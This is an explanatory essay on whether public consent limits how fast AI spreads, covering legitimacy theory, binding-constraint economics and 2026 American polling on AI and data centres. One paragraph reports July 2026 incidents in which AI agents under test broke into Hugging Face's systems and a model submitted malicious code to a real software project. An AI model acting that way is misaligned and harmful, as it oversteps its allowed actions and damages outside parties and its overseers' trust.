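# Public consent as a limit on the pace of transformative AI

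## What would it mean for public consent to set the pace of AI?

Public consent is the willingness of citizens to let an activity go on, expressed through votes, officials, courts, workplaces and purchases. During 2026, investors, policy writers and some people in the technology industry began to argue that artificial intelligence was losing public consent. Some went further and argued that this loss could do more to determine how fast AI spreads than any shortage of chips or electricity, or any AI safety law. The argument matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which companies house in data centres that all have neighbours. The largest, called hyperscale data centres, often draw 50 megawatts or more.

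### Who makes the claim

Two World Economic Forum staff members, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, made an early statement of this idea in March 2026, in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*. They argued that AI cannot keep growing on money, electricity and computing power alone, and that public legitimacy will matter just as much. Speaking for themselves, not the Forum, they called social licence "a prerequisite". They also quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "The industry needs to earn the social permission to consume energy."

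In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* quoted a stricter version of the claim, written for investors. Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, discussing the risks that the November congressional elections posed to markets, wrote: "Public pushback is emerging as a binding constraint, particularly around data center buildout." "Binding constraint" is an economics term with an exact meaning, much narrower than "serious problem".

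Morgan Stanley's later statements differ on how much public opposition will limit data centre construction. In July its head of public policy research said on the bank's podcast that opposition was "reshaping the buildout rather than stopping it". Salvatore (2026), in *Data Centers' Political Battle*, expected projects to face more scrutiny, longer delays and higher costs, but still to be completed. In August a different team at the bank was more pessimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'*, reported its advice that developers should budget for political backlash as they do for land, power or labour. That team attributed the limit to many local decisions that federal policy cannot control.

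The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, warns in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) that governments could repeat the mistake made with nuclear energy if they answer AI's critics with bans. It partly attributes decades of stagnation in nuclear energy to public anxiety after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and to the political decisions that fed that anxiety. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) describes a circular problem that the industry has trouble escaping, in which it has to build to prove that AI is worth having, needs public consent to build, and can get that consent only once people see that AI is worth having.

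These writers agree on the danger, but some make much stronger claims than others. A prerequisite is something a project cannot do without, as a data centre needs both chips and electricians. A binding constraint is the one limit that sets the present pace, so loosening any other would change little. The Blair Institute's warning is a third kind of claim, about what happens to countries over decades.

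*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counted more than 300 local moratoriums (temporary bans, usually to give officials time to write rules) in the United States by the end of October. It also cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Both figures are consistent with consent being a prerequisite, because enough places evidently still gave it, but they are harder to reconcile with the view that consent is already the binding constraint on American construction.

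### Development, deployment and internal use

"The pace of AI" also covers three activities that need different permissions. Development is training and improving AI models inside a company or laboratory. Deployment is putting AI to use outside the laboratory, including providing the buildings and power this needs. Internal use is a laboratory's use of its own models, released or not, for its own work, including research on the next models.

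Public refusal can limit deployment more than development or companies' internal use of AI. Deployment requires customers to buy the product, employers and their staff to accept it at work, and residents to accept data centres nearby. Development also requires data centres for training, but once they are built and powered, a training run needs nothing more from the general public. Internal use depends even less on public consent because there are no customers who could refuse to buy.

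If local refusals leave a laboratory with less compute than it planned, its managers could ration customers and protect research. The public would then have slowed the AI it uses every day but barely affected the AI still in development. Managers might not make that choice, because customers bring in the money that pays for research, but the possibility means that a finding about deployment does not by itself apply to development. The Tony Blair Institute makes a related assumption when it says "Frontier AI development will continue regardless of national policy choices." Its nuclear warning is for countries that fall behind, and it does not predict that the frontier will halt.

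### Legitimacy

Talk of consent and licences draws on the older idea of legitimacy, the belief that a power or activity is rightful and that people should accept it, even if they dislike a given decision. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account early in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, he wrote that authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". He thought this belief came mainly from tradition, the charisma of leaders, and trust in legality. He treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, separate from whether they are right to believe it.

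AI companies are badly placed to claim two of Weber's three sources of legitimacy. They have almost no tradition, and a founder's charisma may work better on investors than on a county zoning board. That leaves legality, which a company can claim by documenting that it followed the rules.

The British political theorist David Beetham thought that belief alone was not enough for legitimacy. *The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham, 1991) treats legitimacy as having several layers: conformity to rules, the justifiability of those rules, and expressed consent. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* sets out the different way each layer can fail. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

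| Beetham's condition | Name for its failure | What failure might look like at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Those in power keep to the rules | Illegitimacy | A developer runs gas turbines without the permit that the law requires |
| Shared beliefs justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | Officials lawfully sign a secret tax deal, and residents think no official should be able to |
| People express their consent | Delegitimation | Voters throw out the council members who approved the site |

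A company can follow all the rules and still fail the other two criteria, which is roughly what puzzles developers who have all their permits. As GSDRC points out, Beetham's inclusion of expressed consent makes people's actions part of the evidence, alongside their perceptions.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. It distinguishes alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who had the right to set those objectives. In the cautionary case of social media, platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but publics still came to resent that a few firms made the rules. If the parallel holds, AI developers could make their systems much safer and still lose public consent.

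Abiri's argument is limited, though, to the power that AI systems hold over people when they rank speech, filter job applicants or triage claims. A farmer fighting a transmission line is objecting to what a company is doing to a place, and may have no view on those uses of AI.

The literature on organisations fits that sort of quarrel better. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy on its approval of the activity as right. An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people find it comprehensible and take it for granted. A data centre that lowers the local property tax can claim pragmatic legitimacy. A town's post office has cognitive legitimacy, since few people question its right to be there. Executives seem to have assumed that AI already had cognitive legitimacy too.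 Several told Axios that the hostility surprised them, since they see AI as being as inevitable as the internet was.

Suchman's categories also explain why some complaints are easier to settle than others. The Morgan Stanley team in Lichtenberg's report separates objections a developer can address through design, such as water use or the loss of farmland, from "societal objections" that no redesign will answer. For example, someone who thinks the whole enterprise is wrong will still object if the developer installs a better cooling system.

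The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if citizens took part in making it, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems. AI companies rely heavily on output legitimacy when they offer medical discoveries, economic growth and a share of the tax revenue, but people at zoning hearings are often asking for a say in the decision. Larger payments may not close that gap, and Garimella suggests that they can widen it because residents read a generous offer as a warning sign.

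The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which comes from satisfaction with what the authorities are currently delivering, from diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that lets people put up with decisions they oppose. A court with deep diffuse support can issue an unpopular ruling and keep its authority. A company new to a county has no such reserve, so a single rise in electricity bills may be enough to turn people against it. Governments may also have little goodwill to draw on. The Tony Blair Institute traces much of the anger about AI to worries about jobs, living costs and weak government that are older than the technology. If so, some people oppose data centres partly because they distrust the officials who vouch for them.

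### Popularity, permits and safety rules

Legitimacy is different from popularity, though the two are easy to confuse. People whose candidate loses an election usually dislike the winner but still pay their taxes. Conversely, billions of people used social media platforms while disputing the platforms' right to make rules.

People also don't reliably act on what they think is rightful. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) says that research on legitimacy has mostly assumed they do, and calls for more attention to behaviour. Someone may consider the AI industry illegitimate but use a chatbot at work every day and never attend a planning meeting, while someone with no objection to AI may fight a data centre because its fans are noisy. Public consent consists of what citizens do, so it can continue while opinion of AI worsens, or fail in a particular town where few people feel strongly about AI.

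Public consent is also different from a legal permit. Mining companies took up the phrase "social licence to operate" in the late 1990s, after finding that a valid government licence did not stop villagers from blocking the road. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes similarly define it as informal public approval, which no statute grants and which a company has to earn. This informality makes it awkward to work with, because no office issues a social licence, it has no expiry date, and a company may learn that it never had one only after spending the money. Lichtenberg reports the Morgan Stanley team's view that the first sign of trouble is likely to be an item on a municipal agenda or a thread in a local Facebook group, well before any lawsuit.

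Safety regulation seems to be the clearest contrast to a limit set by public consent. Safety regulators restrict an activity because they judge it hazardous, and they may do so even when the public is indifferent to it or wants it. A community may withdraw its consent for reasons unrelated to hazard.

The contrast is less clear once the anger turns into law, because the resulting measures are formally regulation but have nothing to do with what an AI model might do. New York's governor paused environmental permits for larger data centres by executive order. Davis and Olson report SemiAnalysis's estimate that the order has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) also lists new regulatory obstacles in Pennsylvania and Texas, and restrictions that legislators have introduced in dozens of other states. Lichtenberg writes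 that Virginia's utility regulator ordered Dominion Energy to devise a way of charging large customers for the lines and substations it builds specially for them.

One way to sort such rules is to ask whether officials would have adopted them if nobody had complained. If not, the rule counts as public refusal, whatever its title. This test is inconclusive in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project waiting to join the state's grid and required developers to disclose their water use, public subsidies and effects on communities. The order seems like a response to voters, but the grid operator also had an engineering reason for an audit, regardless of politics, because the queue of connection requests had passed 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres.

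The sorting is also harder because public anger can fade while the rule it produced stays in force. A builder then faces a legal limit that the public may no longer care about. Data centre investors told Axios in August that they expected much of the political pushback to fade after the November elections.

### What makes a constraint binding

An invented example shows what the Morgan Stanley phrase commits one to. Imagine a country where, in one year, the supply of chips is enough for 20 gigawatts of new data centres, the supply of power is enough for 14, and developers hold permitted sites for 17. A data centre needs all three, so the total is the smallest of the numbers:

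new data centres = min(chips, power, sites) = min(20, 14, 17) = 14 gigawatts

Power is the binding constraint. Economists measure how tightly a limit binds by its shadow price, which is how much more the country would achieve if the limit loosened by one unit. One more gigawatt of power yields one more gigawatt of data centres, so the shadow price of power is 1. The shadow prices of permitted sites and chips are zero, because one more gigawatt of either yields no more data centres.

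Now let opponents go to work on the sites, or let other things change:

| What happens | Chips | Power | Sites | New data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| Opponents block 2 gigawatts of sites | 20 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Opponents block 5 gigawatts of sites | 20 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| No one blocks a site, but power supply grows by 5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Residents block power lines that would carry 4 gigawatts | 20 | 10 | 17 | 10 |

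Suppose a country has enough sites for 17 gigawatts of data centers, but other constraints limit it to building 14. If local opposition blocks 2 gigawatts of sites, some towns will have stopped projects, but the country will still build 14. If opposition blocks 5, the country can build only 12. The first 3 gigawatts blocked have no effect on the total, and each one after that reduces it by a full gigawatt. A tally of blocked projects is therefore poor evidence by itself of how much opposition slows construction, because the effect depends on how many spare sites there were.

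Consent can also become the binding constraint without any change in public opinion. In the fourth row, engineers solve most of the power problem, and the country runs into the existing limit on sites. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) describes the same kind of shift in the Dominican Republic, which grew fast for more than a decade with modest reforms and weak institutions, until a banking crisis struck in 2002. The paper argues that as the economy grew, it had more to gain from better institutions, and a weakness the country had been able to live with began to hold it back.

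The last row shows how the limits interact. Power lines also need permission, and they cross many farms and back gardens. If residents refuse a line, the statistics show a shortage of power, while the permitted sites still total 17 gigawatts. Counting only refused data centres would therefore miss the 4 gigawatts lost because residents withheld consent.

Hausmann and colleagues give the general form of this problem. They write *u* for the welfare of the average member of society, τ for the size of a distortion such as a tax, and λ for the shadow price attached to it. The effect on welfare of a small change in distortion *j* is then

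du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

where μˢ and μᵖ stand for what an activity is worth, at the margin, to society and to private actors. The first term is the direct effect: cut the distortion a little and welfare rises by λⱼ. The sum collects the side effects, as the cut widens or narrows the gaps in every other distorted activity. Side effects can swamp the direct gain. If a country protects both steel and cars with tariffs and then cuts the one on steel, it makes an overprotected car industry more profitable still, and may end up worse off. Since nobody can work out most of these interactions in advance, the three economists recommend going after the constraint with the largest direct effect.

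They also warn against assuming that the largest visible obstacle is the one limiting progress. Abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing, for example, may do almost nothing for growth if firms have no projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, local opposition can be loud and bitter in places where builders would have run out of electricity anyway.

The gigawatt example is simpler than any real case. It assumes that the ingredients are needed in fixed proportions, but a developer short of grid power can buy gas turbines at a higher price. It also covers only one country in one year. A blocked project may move to another state instead of ending (displacement), in which case a limit that binds tightly in one county barely affects the national total. The claim that consent sets the pace of AI therefore needs a place and a date, because consent might bind in northern Virginia in 2027 and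 nowhere else.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

Economists at Harvard worked out a set of signs for finding which limit is binding in a real economy, where no table gives the limits in gigawatts. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) lists four, adapted from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008).

**The shadow price is high.** If something is holding everyone back, people should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and grew slowly in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues noticed that savings were scarce only in Brazil. Brazil was paying real overnight interest rates of over 30% in 1998 and borrowing abroad as much as it could, while El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America and banks with more money than local borrowers wanted.

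Santos and Hani caution that market prices can mislead. Where a government subsidises electricity and the supply keeps failing, the tariff is low even though power is severely short, so an analyst has to estimate the shadow price another way. The same problem applies to consent, because the fee for a building permit is unrelated to how hard the permit is to get. A better measure might be the premium that developers pay for land with approvals over similar land without them.

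**Output changes when the limit changes.** Brazil's economy grew when foreign lenders relaxed and slowed when they became nervous, which again pointed to savings as the limit. In El Salvador, remittances from emigrants rose sharply but investment did not, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances rose. The equivalent test for consent would be a state lifting a moratorium. If construction then jumped, consent had been the limit, and if nothing changed, developers were waiting for something else.

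Salvatore raises the possibility that companies start projects earlier because they fear future opposition, so that spending rises as the limit tightens. Spending would then be a misleading measure of output, and gigawatts in operation would be a safer one.

**People try to get round it.** Factory owners who buy diesel generators show that they cannot rely on the grid. But people also avoid minor nuisances when doing so is easy, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much effort or money they will spend. Trimming a project slightly to stay under New York's 50-megawatt threshold is much weaker evidence of a serious constraint than moving it to another continent.

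**Those who depend least on a limiting factor do best.** In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn relays Ricardo Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are scarce, which suggests that water limits animal life there. If consent limits data centres, the projects that need the least of it, perhaps small or remote ones, should be doing unusually well.

Dani Rodrik used the example of camels in the desert to warn that asking successful firms what troubles them may mislead, because those firms have learned to manage without what is scarce. Hahn was not wholly persuaded, since a camel in the desert would presumably still worry about water. Hahn proposes separating the constraints that slow existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing at all. The same distinction applies to data centres. A developer with twenty sites under way can describe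 the hearings it went through, but there is no record of a company that looked at the local politics and never applied.

Critics of the method raise a problem that also applies to the claim about AI. Mercer-Blackman, writing in *Constraints to growth* about its use at development banks, objects that it seldom yields priorities because almost every problem can be shown to be a major constraint in some context. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, admit after more than a decade of practice that a shortage of finance is very hard to rule out. Santos and Hani therefore insist that the verdict be relative, and that an analyst examine the rival constraints before naming one. If applied only to local opposition, the four tests would probably be positive in many American counties. To show that consent sets the pace, the results would have to be stronger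 for consent than for power, chips or money.

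## Do people object to AI, and how much does it matter to them?

American surveys in 2026 consistently found more people negative about AI than positive, and larger majorities against having a data centre nearby. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, but many people chose a middle answer when a pollster offered one.

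In late June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57% said bad and 42% said good. The positive share was larger in the October poll because people with mixed feelings had to choose a side, not because AI had become much more popular over the summer.

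Three other surveys offered a middle answer: Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

| Survey | Question | Negative | Mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February, 5,119 adults | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
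| Pew Research Center, June, 3,488 adults | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July, 1,320 adults | AI's effect on the country over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm than good, or the reverse | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Political Wire, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | – | 42% |

In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March, 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, according to Gadget Review's *Polling Reveals That Americans Hate AI More Than ICE* (2026).

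It is less clear that opinion of AI is getting worse. Pew's "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly moved since. In the Bentley-Gallup series, the share who see more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. YouGov's polling looks worse for the industry. Axios reported in May that negative views had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

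Most people polled think AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February survey, 63% said so, while 2% said it was advancing too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, more than 70% said "too quickly".

### Disliking AI and refusing a data centre

Opposition to data centres is stronger than dislike of AI and has grown faster. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from 2–18 March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Another 7% were strongly in favour. Gallup modelled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 53% in the same survey and has never exceeded 63%.

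Gallup found 71% opposed to local data centres, but Annenberg found only 49% over nearly the same weeks. This is probably because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, as a quarter did when it asked again in the summer. Gallup's figure therefore probably includes many people with no strong view. Strong opposition varies less between the two pollsters (48% for Gallup and 44% in Annenberg's summer survey) and is a better guide to who might turn up at a hearing.

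Annenberg's total rose 12 points in four months, to 61% in June and July. Its respondents' expectations of AI itself changed by no more than the margin of error over the same period. Less than a year earlier, in September 2025, a poll by the climate news site Heatmap had found the public evenly split on data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

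Opposition to data centres thus grew without a matching change in opinion of AI. Annenberg also found that heavy AI users oppose a local data centre about as often as people who never use AI (60% compared with 64%). If that is right, a campaign that made AI more popular might do very little to help a data centre get planning permission.

People also object more to data centres that are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll cited in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

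### Party and age

Majorities of both parties oppose local data centres, but more Democrats do, and more strongly. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. An August survey of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts found total opposition of 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

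The Republican majority is fragile, however. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a Politico/Public First poll in which 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed data centres within three miles of their homes, but only 33% of Donald Trump voters did.

Some of the party difference may have more to do with who governs than with AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. Pew likewise found that Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans gained it. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during this period,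 and another change of party could reverse the pattern again even if people's views of the technology itself stayed the same.

Views of AI have worsened most among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. A Gallup survey cited by Axios found only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 hopeful about AI. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), Gallup also found that the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36% to 22%, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Surveys disagree on whether opposition to data centres varies by age. Annenberg found the most opposition among under-30s, at 70%, but Gallup found no meaningful difference between age groups.

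### The reasons people give

When Gallup asked opponents of local data centres to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, including traffic and better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were objections to AI itself. People who supported local data centres mainly mentioned jobs.

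Electricity bills rank first in other surveys. The polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, and Lundry reports that 23% named higher bills as their main worry about data centres. AI harms and strain on the grid followed at 15% each, and water at 13%. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bills.

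But the reason someone gives may not be what drives the opposition. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which support depended more on whether people expected a data centre to make their community a better place to live than on any other single factor. Similarly, in Gallup's March figures, people worried about the cost and supply of energy were only 8 points more likely to oppose a data centre than people who were not, while the gap for worry about the environment was 26 points. Some of the environmental gap may be partisan, since environmental worry goes along with party, but the small gap for energy worries suggests that opposition is not all about bills.

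Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard something similar in focus groups. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Telling them that data centres also run GPS and Netflix did not help much, because those services already worked fine.

Complaints about AI itself centre on jobs and privacy. Pew found that 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped (Balara 2026, *Fox News Poll*). Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm.

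AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about the technology's long-term effect on jobs. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, an annual review of the field cited by The New Republic, 73% of experts expected a positive effect, compared with 23% of the public.

Many people don't trust the government or companies to manage these problems. In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

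### How much it weighed in the November elections

A common opinion can have little effect on how people vote or act. Political scientists call an issue's weight in those decisions its salience. Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, AI seemed to have little salience. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults on 8–12 October about the most important issues in their vote, letting them name several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 35% AI.

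The exit polls, which question people as they vote, seemed to give a different result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. Both networks also found 76% opposed to a data centre in their community. American networks have long pooled their exit polling, so the matching numbers are probably a single finding.

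Yet Buchanan's post-election polling found that AI drove the vote of just 1% of voters. In TrueDot's survey, data centres ranked 14th out of 15 issues, with 3% naming them as their most important issue.

These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. The exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, and people tend to rate many issues as important. In the NBC figures Lundry gives, government corruption mattered to 90% of voters, the cost of living to 89%, the war in Iran to 74%, immigration enforcement to 73%, and AI and data centres to 56%. These shares total 382%, so the average voter counted nearly four of the five issues as important. TrueDot and Cygnal made people choose between issues, and an issue that nearly everyone ranks fourth is almost no one's first choice.

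TrueDot also measured how much the question's wording affected the answers. It split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. But because the split was random, the 24-point gap is good evidence that the exit-poll format overstates how much the issue matters to voters.

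The low numbers may understate concern about data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that nobody would have named data centres as a top issue in 2024, and that voters who worry about electricity prices may tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. Lundry makes much the same observation and differs mostly in calling this an "affordability election". He argues that a data centre was the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that people could see and vote against.

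Voting for Congress is a harder test, because a voter had to give something up to act on the issue. CBS found that 62% of Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community, yet self-identified Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to campaign on. That may be true, but it makes it hard to disprove the claim that data centres decided the election.

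Opposition can still hurt builders. A congressional candidate has positions on everything from abortion to Iran, but a local ballot measure covers a single issue, so even the side favoured on an issue that ranks fourteenth can win easily. Voters took the restrictive side in almost every data-centre measure that day. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can read that as permission to act, since few voters would punish them for it.

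### People who dislike AI and use it anyway

More than a billion people use AI. In the United States, Pew found in February that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. A Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Its sample of online volunteers may overstate use somewhat, and its question was broader than Pew's. In NBC's polls, use rose from 48% in December to 56% in March, when negative views of AI exceeded positive ones by 20 points.

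AI use can be read as a sign of acceptance, because people keep using a product they find worthwhile, whatever they tell pollsters. Rutgers found that 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes, which no employer can require. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, 5% said chatbots hurt it, and about half did not use them at all. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who already like AI are more likely to start using it.

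The other reading is that people use AI because they feel unable to refuse it. In a Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which most of them never asked for. Daily users in the Rutgers survey were about as likely to be worried as everyone else (48% against 50%). A student who fears that classmates will get ahead by using a chatbot may use one too and resent it.

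Seeing what people do when the pressure to use AI lifts would help to distinguish those who accept it from those who use it reluctantly. If an employer stopped requiring an AI tool and most staff kept using it, that would show they had accepted it. Search companies could test this with a clearly visible switch to turn off AI summaries. Researchers could also ask people how much money they would want to give up AI by themselves, and how much if all their colleagues or classmates gave it up too. A much lower second amount would mean that much of the use comes from fear of falling behind.

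On the available evidence, neither reading fits everyone. Far more people use AI in their own time than say their job requires it, so compulsion cannot explain most of the use. But accepting a chatbot evidently doesn't mean accepting everything else that AI companies want to do. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job application or parole without human supervision. Annenberg found that heavy users are no keener than anyone else to have a data centre nearby.

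### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most of the world. Across many countries, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited by Axios.

Respondents in China are among the most positive about AI in international surveys. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reproduced in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

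A difference of 44 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may reflect more than differences in opinion. Ipsos recruits people online, and in countries with large rural populations, online panels tend to miss poorer and less connected people. Respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. For these reasons, changes within one country are usually more trustworthy than comparisons of levels between countries.

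Even if every respondent in China answered honestly, the 83% figure would measure only what people think of AI products. The American surveys show that such opinions are a poor guide to whether the same people would accept a data centre next door. Public attitudes also limit construction only where citizens have some way to act on them. High approval in China is therefore compatible with real consent, but also with people having few ways to refuse.

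### After the security incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. In October, the UK AI Security Institute described another July test, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. If safety failures drive public opinion, surveys from the autumn should be less favorable to AI than those from the spring.

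Some people object to AI. In a YouGov poll from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A week later, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

The timing fits the incidents and the election campaign equally well, since candidates were attacking data centres on television every night. Demand for rules was also high beforehand. Annenberg finished most of its interviews before the news could have spread, and 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. ABC's 57% in October came from a question with no middle answer, so it cannot be compared with the lower figures from June.

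Opposition to data centres barely changed, if at all. Gallup found 71% opposed in March, and Quinnipiac found 72% in late September. The exit polls found 76%, but they covered only voters, who may differ from other adults. The steep rise that Annenberg recorded had ended by the time of the break-in or soon after. The incidents may have made Americans more worried about AI, but there is no sign that they made people less willing to live near data centres, which most already opposed. Repeating Annenberg's survey with the same questions would be the best way to check both findings.

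## At what points can public refusal slow AI down?

Public opposition affects a project only when someone with the authority to stop it acts. Political scientists use the term "veto points" for the stages of a decision at which one body can stop or delay a project. Ellen Immergut used the idea in the early 1990s to explain why Switzerland, France and Sweden developed very different public health insurance, although doctors opposed it in all three. She concluded that how strongly doctors objected mattered less than whether the political system gave them a way to block a law, such as the Swiss referendum.

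Opponents of AI similarly have a better chance of slowing some projects than others. People may object as strongly to an insurer's claims software as to a data centre, but only the data centre has to go before a zoning board.

### Who can say no, and for how long

Opponents have a much easier task when a project needs permission before it can operate, as a data centre or a driverless taxi does, because they can win if officials simply do nothing. A chatbot is legal until someone forbids it, so opponents have to persuade a legislature, regulator or court to act, often after millions of people have started using it.

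Town and county boards hold most of the power over data centre sites. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a toolkit from a research group critical of the industry, recommends moratoriums of at least 180 days, the length Coweta County, Georgia, chose. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those above 12,500. A temporary pause can lead to a permanent ban, though a developer may respond by applying in the next county.

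A power company can also delay a site that has every local approval. AI Now lists the utility AEP Ohio's pause on new data-centre connections, which lasted until July 2025. But AEP was short of transmission capacity, so the pause is better evidence of a power limit than of lost public consent.

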